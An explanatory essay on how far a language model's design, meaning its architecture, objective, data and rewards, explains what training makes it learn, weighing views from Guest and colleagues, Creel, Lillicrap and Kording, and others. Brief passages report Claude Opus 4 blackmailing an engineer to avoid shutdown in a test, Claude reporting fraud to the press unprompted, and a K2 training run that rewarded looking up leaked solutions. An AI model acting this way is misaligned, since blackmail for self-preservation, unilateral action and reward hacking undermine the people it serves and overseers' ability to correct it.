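# How far does knowing a language model's design explain what it learns?

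## What developers choose and what training decides

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers choose an arrangement of mathematical operations, a quantity for training to minimise, a rule for adjusting the model, and a collection of text. They do not choose the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the finished model does with any given input. A long automatic computation sets those. Researchers disagree about whether someone who made all the design choices therefore understands what the model has learned and knows what it will do with an input that was not in its training data, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "understand".

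### From text to a probability

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current open models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces back to 1994. The method finds the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, replaces the pair with a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a symbol, which may later merge with "e". GPT-2's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens in 2019, and Gemma 3's had 262,000 in 2025.

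Human choice and automatic counting both already shape the vocabulary at this stage. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six open models with their data and code. The team chose the vocabulary size, about 250,000 tokens for the larger models, and the 25 gigabytes of text in which to count pairs, roughly 24% of it Arabic. The pair counts then determined which tokens entered the vocabulary.

The architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that turns tokens into a prediction. The K2 models use the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts:

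- **Attention** moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. If one token gets 0.7 and another 0.3, the output is 0.7 of the first value plus 0.3 of the second. A mask sets the proportion for every later position to zero, so the model cannot copy the token it has to predict.
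- **The feed-forward layer** works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (in the 2017 design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by another matrix.

After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues chose the order of these steps and the size of every matrix, and training set the values in the matrices. When they inspected the trained model, many of the attention units appeared to follow the grammatical and semantic structure of sentences, although the architecture contains no rules of grammar.

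### The objective and gradient descent

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the objective is to predict the next token. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.5, 0.11 when it assigns 0.9, and 4.61 when it assigns 0.01. Nobody has to label the answers, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text, as course material from Vassar College (2025) explains. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss even if they compute them differently.

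Training starts from random weights. A number called the random seed fixes these and the order of the data. The computer takes a batch of text, works out the loss, and calculates for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

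Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The K2 Team used AdamW, a common refinement that adapts the step for each weight. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes gradient descent as a search algorithm in which a person states the problem and the computer finds some solution that no person wrote.

Developers copy some numbers in a recipe from other models or choose them by experiment, rather than deriving them. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention settings of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. It set learning rates by trying many values on small models and finding that the best one fell roughly with the square root of the number of active weights. It halved a planned batch size because smaller batches had given a lower training loss in three small experiments.

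### Data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Four of the K2 models trained on about 22 trillion tokens each. With that much text, developers choose the sources, filters and proportions, and learn much of what the text contains by counting afterwards. Other language models had written about 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text. The team examined programming exercises generated by GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found that 73% ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, so it removed the phrase. In the mathematics data, questions about prime numbers made up 4% of the problems but 59% of the over-long solutions from one of the two models that wrote them.

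Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more specific dataset. To turn a general text predictor into a chatbot, developers collect examples of good replies, and the model learns to predict them as it would any other text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead trains on its own attempts. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The K2 Team had the model try the same task several times, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. The update then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

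Developers can write the rewards by hand. For factual questions that had an answer, the K2 Team gave 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for an admission of not knowing. Guessing on these questions therefore gives a higher average reward than admitting ignorance when the guess has more than a one in four chance of being right. For questions the model should decline, the team rewarded only the admission. Developers set other rewards less directly. On mathematics and science tasks, the team had another language model judge answers that simple rules could not settle. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on another open family of models, describes a stricter scheme in which every reward comes from checking or running the output. For example, code is rewarded only if it passes all the tests.

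The table sorts the recipe of the largest K2 model by what people wrote and what a computation filled in.

| Part of the recipe | People wrote | A computation filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Vocabulary size, merging rule, text for counting | Which strings became tokens |
| Architecture | 61 layers, vectors of 6,144 numbers, 48 query heads per layer | The values of 379 billion weights |
| Objective and optimiser | Loss formula, peak learning rate of 0.00014, 33.6 million tokens per step | 450,000 successive updates in pretraining |
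| Data | Sources, filters, proportions | The wording of the synthetic documents |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, reward rules, instructions to the judging models | The attempts, and the judging models' scores |

### Narrow and wide design knowledge

Design knowledge is knowledge of what developers specify before training. Narrowly defined, it covers the architecture, objective, optimiser and initialisation. A wider definition adds the choice of training data. Writers on the subject switch between the two definitions. Gyges's recipe for a neural network leaves out data and consists only of matrices, gradient descent and an objective. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* counts the training data among the conditions that engineers set. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also includes data as one of four ingredients, alongside architecture,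 task and learning rule.

The difference can change the answer to the main question. The K2 Team trained models of the same size, 1.5 billion weights, on different mixtures of text. One mixture had 4.1% instruction-style data and more web text, and its model averaged 36.6 on 13 benchmarks. Another had 13.1% instruction-style data, and its model averaged 40.5. Someone with only narrow design knowledge could not have told the two models apart. The team also did roughly the reverse, training two models with different architectures on the same text. One of them used about a seventh as many weights per token as the other, yet trailed it by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks. (Similar scores do not show that two models work in the same way, so neither comparison settles how much of the learned algorithm comes from the data.)

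Developers can also choose training data without fully knowing what it contains. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can inspect every training sample, but no one has yet found a simple description of the data's overall distribution.

### New inputs

Generalisation is what a trained model does on inputs that were not in its training data. A new input is in distribution if it is of the same kind as the training data, and out of distribution if it is of a different kind. In an example on the blog of Neptune, a software company, the training data consists of strings such as "ab" and "aabb", in which every a comes before every b and there are equally many of each. A longer string that follows both rules but is missing from the data is in distribution. A string that opens with b is out of distribution because it breaks the ordering rule. Most of the models in the example still kept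 the numbers of a and b equal when they continued such a string.

With a real language model, it is much harder to tell whether a test question is new to the model, since nobody has read the training data. The K2 Team searched its own data for passages that overlapped with test questions and removed 88,625 documents. The team warns that its method misses paraphrased or translated questions, so a test question that seems new may still have a near copy in the data.

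The letter strings also show why a perfect fit to the training data does not determine what a model will do on other inputs. One possible rule is to make the total numbers of a's and b's equal. Another is to count the a's and then write that many b's. Both rules fit every training string, but given "baa", the first adds one b and the second adds two. When several rules fit all the data, the problem is called underdetermination. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit equally well. One kind is a simplicity bias, which favours functions with short or simple descriptions.

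Inductive bias can come from the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights, and more data can make it matter less. *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021) warned that a built-in bias may be only "data in disguise", which stops helping once real data is plentiful and does harm where the bias does not apply. The essay also raised the practical question of which test examples one can expect a given type of model to handle after training on given data.

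### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. A chess program written by hand shows how the levels differ. The computational level is the problem to be solved, which is choosing the move most likely to lead to a win from a given position. The algorithmic level is the procedure for solving it, such as looking several moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions, and assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. The implementation level is how the machine stores the board and carries out the steps. Because the programmer wrote the procedure, they can describe the program at all three levels.

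Ku and colleagues hold that people know a language model's computational level well because they wrote the training objective. The purpose of human language is less settled, and *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) notes a dispute over whether it is to structure thought or to communicate. Training produces the model's algorithms and internal representations, which no developer specified. At the implementation level, anyone with the weights can read every number but still has to work out which groups of numbers carry out which step.

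Some arguments go wrong because people apply the levels to different things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that earlier work applied them to the learning process. In that case, "the algorithm" means the learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, which developers know. When people apply the levels to the trained model, "the algorithm" means the procedure that the weights carry out, which developers may not know.

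### Three readings of "explicitly designed"

People sometimes say that language models are explicitly designed to learn general patterns, which apply beyond the training examples, and not just to memorise those examples. This can mean three different things.

Developers' documents can support claims about what they intended a model to learn. For example, when the K2 Team trained a model to use search tools, it randomly varied the tools' names and descriptions so that the model would not depend on one wording.

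**The objective rewards it.** This means that a model with the general pattern gets a lower loss or a higher reward than one without it. Whether this is true depends on the formula and the data, not on what anyone hoped for. During the K2 Team's reinforcement learning, an access token inside the practice environments mistakenly gave access to the team's private repositories, where the model could find solutions to its tasks. The team wanted the model to become skilled at solving the tasks, but a reward based only on the correct result is just as high when the model has looked up the solution.

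The strongest claim is that a model's design determines which patterns it learns. Developers' expectations about a design do not establish this. Vaswani and colleagues marked word order with sine waves because they expected these to help the model learn relative positions. When they had the model learn the position markers during training instead, the results were nearly identical.

Any of the three can hold without the others. A developer who wants only a good text compressor may still use an objective that rewards general patterns. In the letter-string example, both rules have the same loss, so the objective can reward having a general rule without determining which one the model learns. When a rule and a stored list of examples have the same loss, the architecture and the optimiser might still lead training to the rule every time.

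## The view that engineers understand what they have built

Some researchers reject the claim that nobody understands language models, arguing that people know how these systems work because people designed them. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) defend this position for artificial neural networks in general, which include language models. They take the word "mysterianism" from philosophy, where it means the view that humans cannot understand the human mind. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of a machine that engineers designed.

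### What the builders know

According to Guest and colleagues, builders know a network's structure because they put it together. They also know what the network is for (its functional role) and the mathematical function it has to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs. For a language model, the structure is the transformer, the role is to continue text, and the function maps the tokens so far to next-token probabilities.

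The claim about the function is weaker than it sounds, because developers know what kind of function they want and have many samples of it, but have no formula for it. Multiplication has a formula, so someone who trains a network to multiply can check any answer with a calculator. Web text provides trillions of examples of what came next, but no formula for what should come next in a sentence that nobody has written yet. The dispute is about what the function does between and beyond the samples.

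*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes the related argument that people can always understand a software system, including one that learns from data, through its design and goals, and also through its inputs, outputs and effects. A bank that deploys a credit-scoring model has decided that the model is fit for lending, so it should have reasons for that decision. Kroll calls deploying the model without such reasons malpractice, and does not accept complexity as an excuse.

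This is a good argument for holding developers responsible. It gives less support to the idea that knowing the design is enough, because people learn about a system's outputs and effects by testing the finished system. Kroll accepts that learned programs are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, and that understanding them well enough may take careful experiments or new data. He gives the example of a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, and says that the bank's evaluation should reject such a model. To do so, the bank first has to find out that the model relies on clothing, which it could not learn from the learning algorithm alone.

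In the talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?* (2016), Yarkoni objected to the "mysterian" view a decade before Guest and colleagues. He found it surprising because people who say they don't understand neural networks often understand an enormous amount about them. He also found it troubling because, if it were true, there would be little hope of ever finding out what networks learn. The second point is a reason to wish the view were false, but it is not evidence against it. He advised studying architectures and algorithms and largely leaving aside what information a network contains. Learning mechanics, which explains trained models by the conditions of their training, takes a somewhat similar approach.

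Guest and colleagues argue that experts deny knowing what they know about language models because making "artificial intelligence" seem mysterious helps sell it. Some companies may profit from mystery, but others have profited from the opposite claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that researchers at leading AI companies publicly contradicted the firm. A commercial motive for making either claim does not show whether it is true.

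### One unit and many

Guest and colleagues also argue from the parts to the whole. A network consists of many small units, and each does roughly the arithmetic of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With one input x, the formula is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Suppose a logistic unit predicts a student's probability of passing an exam from the number of hours studied. The probability reaches one half at μ hours, and s sets how gradually it rises. If μ is 3 and s is 1, a student who studies for 3 hours has a probability of 0.5, and one who studies for 5 hours has 0.88. Statisticians understand how this unit works, and Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are thousands of them.

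Suppose a single unit takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. No choice of weights makes it do this. The unit computes w₁x + w₂y + b and outputs 1 when the result is above zero, which is where the logistic formula gives more than one half. To output 0 for (0, 0), it needs b to be zero or negative. To output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs both w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. The unit therefore also outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the correct output is 0.

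Three units can do the task if two of them feed the third, and they can do it in more than one way:

- **Network A** has one unit that switches on when x + y is above 0.5 and another that switches on when x + y is above 1.5. The output is 1 when the 0.5 unit is on and the 1.5 unit is off.
- **Network B** has one unit that switches on when x − y is above 0.5 and another that switches on when y − x is above 0.5. The output is 1 when either is on.

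| Input (x, y) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0), not in the training data | 0 | 1 |

Network A checks whether the total is about one, while Network B checks whether the inputs differ. They have the same architecture and the same kind of unit, and both get all four training examples right. To predict the trained network's answer for (2, 0), someone who knew only those facts would also have to read the weights or know that training favours one solution over the other. Each network here has nine weights, so finding the answer takes a minute, but the largest K2 model has 379 billion. Understanding a single unit is enough to calculate the output of any number of units from their weights, but not to know what the units do together.

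### The limits of the appeal to Turing completeness

Guest and colleagues hold that neural networks, being statistical models, can provide only correlations. A common answer is that networks can in principle compute anything. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network with one layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. A transformer that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back is Turing complete, meaning that with enough room it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. On this argument, a trained model could be using any algorithm, so nobody can claim to understand it without finding out which one.

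The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them from a given body of text. A network that could in principle sort a list may, after training, only have stored some sorted lists. Real models are also finite. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it can read back only a limited amount of its own text.

A system can be Turing complete and still be well understood. Engineers understand ordinary programming languages very well, and these are Turing complete, but they may not understand a particular long program that somebody else wrote in one. So the theorems answer the claim that the architecture by itself restricts a network to correlations, but they leave open whether a trained language model has learned anything more. A defender of Guest and colleagues could still be right that training only produces statistical shortcuts.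 Showing this would require evidence from trained models, which knowing the architecture does not supply.

### Pendulums

Guest and colleagues write that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways that people cannot predict or control, yet experts understand how they work. They are right that unpredictability does not prove a lack of understanding. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, obeys short equations that physicists know exactly. But when it swings widely, a tiny error in measuring its starting position grows until the forecast is useless.

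Forecasts of a language model fail for a different reason. Anyone with the weights knows both them and the input tokens exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow. They can get the model's probabilities by running it, but it is hard to say anything useful about them beforehand.

Physicists can describe how a double pendulum will behave even from starting positions that nobody has tried. If there is no friction, its total energy stays constant, so it can never rise above a certain height. Small swings are regular and large ones can be chaotic. These statements follow from equations with five constants: two lengths, two masses and the strength of gravity. A language model's architecture also supports some statements about every possible input. The model's probabilities always add up to one, and because of the mask, a prediction never depends on later tokens. Knowing this is part of understanding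 the model, but it does not help predict whether the model will get a new question right.

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about computer simulations in the 2000s. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. The equations for a single pendulum can be solved on paper and those for a double pendulum need a computer, but in their view the terms relate to the world in the same way in both cases. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that knowing what the terms stand for is a narrower matter than knowing how the computation gets from the equations to a result.

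Frigg and Reiss could take for granted that the symbols in a model's equations stand for physical quantities. In the pendulum's equations, one symbol stands for a length and another for a mass. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that machine-learning models generally contain no explicit representations of such quantities, and that they have too many weights for anyone to follow directly how each is adjusted. A language model's developers do not decide what any individual weight should stand for.

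### Databases and compressed data

Guest and colleagues do say that we don't know what data a network stores, either exactly or in approximate form. They compare a network to a database, which holds information about the world without understanding it. Someone can know perfectly well how a database works without knowing everything stored in it.

Unlike a database, a language model has no query system separate from its records. People wrote the database's query language, so if a search for the word "apple" returns forty documents, an engineer can say why each of them is there. In a language model, the same weights hold what the model has taken from its data and determine how it responds to a query, and training set them for both roles at once.

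Calling the weights compressed data also leaves open how they compress it. A full table of the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Since 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, a table with 5,050 entries loses nothing. The procedure children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying, is much shorter still. All three give every sum in that range, but neither table has an entry for 250 + 317, while the procedure gives 567. Someone who knows only that a system stores the sums in compressed form cannot predict whether it will add larger numbers correctly.

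*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly becomes good at examples it has not seen. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time. The training data can be the same before and after the switch, so the data alone cannot explain the change. Much of the work on grokking used small networks on artificial tasks, and it does not establish how much of a large language model's knowledge is general rather than memorised. It does show that two networks can both be described as "stored data" and still behave very differently on new inputs.

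### Undisclosed decisions

Outsiders are often ignorant of things that developers know. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that companies benefit when people confuse this ignorance with the developers' own. A company chooses its training data, the criteria for assessing that data, and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can also alter a user's text before the model receives it, or the model's text before the user sees it. If the public does not know about these choices, it is because the company has not published them. Salvaggio gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk had promised would seek the truth about the universe. According to Salvaggio, much of what set Grok apart was a line in a hidden prompt that told it to give "truthful and based insights".

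Salvaggio also applies this reasoning to a test by the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. In 84% of the attempts, the model threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because the prompt left only blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown, and the model wrote text that suited the scenario. He says the same of a test in which Claude, after instructions to act boldly in service of its values, reported fraud in an imaginary drug trial to the authorities and the press.

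Salvaggio's account gives a reason not to read moral deliberation into either result, but it explains the blackmail figure only after the fact. A story in which the assistant accepts the shutdown also fits the scenario, and the same account would have explained that outcome just as well if it had occurred in 84% of the attempts. The account does not explain why blackmail was more common, or predict how often it would occur if the engineer were faithful to his wife. Salvaggio grants that nobody knows how the networks process "all that math".

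Developers of open models publish their training recipes, which makes it possible to distinguish what developers keep secret from what they don't know. The K2 Team knew every decision in its published recipe, but it still had to run experiments to compare mixtures of training text. Disclosure would tell the public what developers know, which matters a great deal for accountability, but it would not add to the developers' own knowledge.

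### Different meanings of "understand"

McNeill (2022) describes the puzzle behind this dispute in *Interpreting opacity*. We know everything that goes on inside a neural network, and usually its training data and design decisions too, yet leading designers say their systems are in some sense inexplicable. He concludes that there must be several different things to explain, and that a complete description of the parts explains only some of them.

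Guest and colleagues complain that "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate. The related term "opacity" has long had a technical definition. In Humphreys's version, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if they could never know them all because of the kind of creature they are. A process can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another, and which elements are relevant depends on the case. Guest and colleagues count the structure, the purpose and the target function as relevant. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer will also count the steps that led to it.

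The definition also supports Guest and colleagues on one point. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, many of them programs that people had written line by line, and he judged most of them essentially opaque because no human can follow so many computations. If that is what opacity means, neural networks are not unusually opaque. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, answers that speed is the wrong test, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a person can examine it afterwards and understand it.

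Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with its actual hardware and data. She adds that, in machine learning, people use "transparency" for both the learning algorithm and the learned one. Applied to a language model, her scheme looks like this:

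| Kind of transparency | What developers have |
|---|---|
| Functional, for the learning algorithm | They wrote the rule that adjusts the weights |
| Functional, for the learned algorithm | They did not write it and have to discover it |
| Structural | They know how the code multiplies matrices, but not thereby how the weights carry out a learned procedure |
| Run | They can record the input, the hardware and every intermediate number |

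Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different things. Guest and colleagues are right about the learning algorithm and the matrix arithmetic, but their opponents are usually talking about the algorithm the model has learned. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif notes that the word "opacity" is also ambiguous, since writers use it sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who study it.

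The learned algorithm can matter even to people who know a system's purpose and design. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep learning to decide which particle collisions to record. The selection keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. The physicists would know the new selector's purpose and design, but some of them wanted to be able to check why it discarded particular collisions. The data from a discarded collision is lost, so they could not go back later and look for a mistake.

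Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, agrees that neural networks are not literally black boxes, since their makers know so much about their architecture, but holds that the way a trained network reaches its outputs is often opaque even to them. To describe what is missing, she uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see what its characteristic consequences will be without doing the exact calculation.

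By this standard, physicists understand the double pendulum even though they cannot forecast its motion, which is the conclusion Guest and colleagues want. Engineers who can run a network but cannot anticipate its behaviour even in outline understand it less well. Whether a network meets the standard also depends on people's skills and background knowledge, so one that is unintelligible today may become intelligible later. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists who adopted neural networks gained predictive accuracy but lost understanding of the brain. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that the networks are hard to understand but deny that any such trade-off is fundamental.

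### The question that definitions do not settle

People who agree on all these definitions can still have a factual disagreement about whether knowing a model's design lets anyone predict what it will do with new inputs. Guest and colleagues need not accept prediction as a test of understanding, since they hold that experts can understand a system without being able to predict it. But then their claim to understand language models gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to rely on one.

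Knowing the design does sometimes support such predictions. Buijsman and Durán discuss a neural network from 2018 that learned to imitate a slower physical model of the climate. It was accurate on data like its training data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees above the training range. An engineer who knew that range could reasonably have expected errors beyond it, though not their exact form.

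Knowing the data can also explain success. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works well partly because the library of known single-domain shapes is nearly complete, so new proteins rarely differ much from those in its training data. The network learned the results of folding rather than the process. Buijsman and Durán cite researchers who found that it can correctly predict the folded shape of a haemoglobin chain without the haem, the iron-containing part the chain needs to fold that way in nature.

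In both cases, the useful knowledge was about the training data, so it counts as design knowledge only in the wide sense. It helped in judging where the network would be reliable, but it did not identify the rule the network had learned, which one would need to know to choose between Network A and Network B. If the strongest claim for design knowledge is right, someone with the full recipe for a language model should be able to make that choice before anyone runs the model on the new input.

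## The view that a model's training conditions explain what it learns

Some researchers concede that nobody can read a learned rule off a language model's billions of weights, but still think the model's design (its objective, architecture, learning rule and data together) explains why training produced that network rather than another. A clear early statement of this view comes from neuroscience, where researchers can describe either a brain's connections or how the brain came to have them.

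### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students can learn to understand the code in a university course. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They would accept as an explanation a description that let someone write such a network directly, without training it. This standard is stricter than de Regt's, which requires only that people can foresee a theory's characteristic consequences.

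They use two games to explain why such a description may not exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. However many rules a book on Go contains, a player could still learn a lot from the ones it leaves out.

Lillicrap and Kording think that most tasks people care about resemble Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts cannot be derived from a principle, so a system that knows them has to store each one.

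This is a good reason to expect a complete description of a language model to be long, but parts of it might still be short. For example, a model could store millions of unrelated facts and use one simple procedure to look them up. A large network can also have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity always stays within six dimensions, because its connections follow a simple pattern. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may one day describe trained networks compactly, or prove that it is impossible.

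Lillicrap and Kording prefer the recipe partly because people can do more with it. Someone who has only a trained image classifier can do little except classify images, whereas someone with the recipe can change it to build a network for a different task. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Other neuroscientists similarly argued for organising their field around objectives, learning rules and architectures, the three components people specify when designing an artificial network.

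The recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that one person could read every image label aloud to another, but the listener would not grasp the whole. The problem is greater with language models. Even the largest K2 model has far fewer weights than its training data had tokens, so the full recipe is longer than the network it is meant to explain. The same short program would also learn Arabic from Arabic text and chess notation from records of chess games, so explaining why a model learned one and not the other requires the data.

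### Reasoning from the objective

Without reading a network's weights, one can still ask what it would have to do to get a low loss. The 2022 essay *Simulators* applies this reasoning to "GPT", its label for any transformer trained to predict the next token.

The argument starts with the loss formula, under which a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each token the probability with which it comes next. That probability depends on who is writing. Suppose each question in a collection of quizzes has two possible answers. Careful writers, who are right 90% of the time, wrote half the responses, and careless writers, who are right 30% of the time, wrote the other half. A model that ignores the writer does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.6, and its average loss is 0.67. A model that can tell the writers apart gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for a careful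 writer and 0.3 for a careless one, which lowers the average loss to 0.47.

Training therefore rewards a model for using clues about the writer, and for predicting both mistakes and correct answers. When the writer is careless, the best prediction gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, even if the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

People can combine words in so many ways that most prompts never occur in the training data, so a model could not continue them well from a stored list. It has to learn regularities that hold across many texts. A program generates text with such a model by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. If the text so far reads like the work of a physicist, a good predictor continues it as a physicist would. The author calls the model a "simulator" and the characters it produces "simulacra",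 and compares the model to the laws of physics, under which many different things can happen.

This suggests that a model's score on a test depends on whom the prompt leads it to imitate. The essay quotes a user who got the correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". It also suggests that a pretrained model should not try to make future text easier to predict, because in pretraining its output never affects the text it sees next.

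The argument does not show how a real model achieves its low loss. Suppose the careless quiz writers also make spelling mistakes. A model could keep track of what each writer seems to know, or it could lower the probability of the right answer whenever it sees a misspelling. If spelling separates the two groups perfectly, both methods give a loss of 0.47, so the loss does not show which one the model uses. But the methods give different predictions for an expert who spells badly, and "modelling the author" describes the first much better than the second.

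The essay acknowledges this gap. It calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that training has produced a model directed at prediction rather than at something else that happened to coincide with it during training. It also notes that many "laws of physics" may fit the training data equally well but diverge on other inputs, and it leaves open what the relevant inductive biases are.

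The essay's reasoning also applies mainly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own output, so the reason for expecting the model not to influence later text no longer holds. Anyone applying this reasoning to a current chatbot has to repeat it for every reward its developers used, and may miss something, as the K2 Team did when it rewarded looking up a solution as much as working one out.

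### Learning mechanics

*Simulators* considers where training would lead if it went perfectly. Simon and colleagues want to calculate what actually happens during training. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. The weights correspond to an object's position and the gradient to the force.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic because researchers can see all four ingredients of training (architecture, task, learning rule and data), and a computer can record every weight, gradient and intermediate number. Researchers therefore start with the rules of the system, which in most sciences they have to infer from its behaviour. Simon and colleagues conclude that learning is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is hidden, since the four ingredients interact in non-linear ways and involve enormous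 numbers of quantities at once. They agree with Guest and colleagues that nothing about the learning process is hidden, but disagree about how well anyone understands it, calling current understanding "primitive".

They give five lines of evidence that a theory is possible. One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Without its non-linear functions, a network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. The smallest interesting case has two weights, a and b, and has to learn to multiply its input by some number s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². If the weights start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, their product u = ab grows according to

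du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at the target s. Starting from 0.01, it gets halfway to a target of 4 by time 0.75, but halfway to a target of 1 only by time 2.3. With suitable data and starting weights, training in a larger network of this kind splits into many such equations, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. The network learns the strong patterns first, and if training stops early it may never learn the weak ones. Non-linear networks often learn simpler functions first too, which is one reason researchers attribute a simplicity bias to them.

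Other results come from imagining networks of infinite width, meaning infinitely many units in each layer. Physicists similarly derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container of gas. Researchers studying the infinite limit found that networks can learn in two ways. In "lazy" learning, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" learning, the weights reorganise to reflect the structure of the data.

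Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment that Chizat and colleagues had published in 2019. They trained a network of 200 units to imitate a network of three units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units grew and clustered around the directions of the other network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, which is called lazy learning, although the loss still fell. One number in the design therefore explains a difference inside the trained network that a falling loss would not reveal. However, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the theory of lazy learning may explain why very wide networks train successfully but not how networks learn features.

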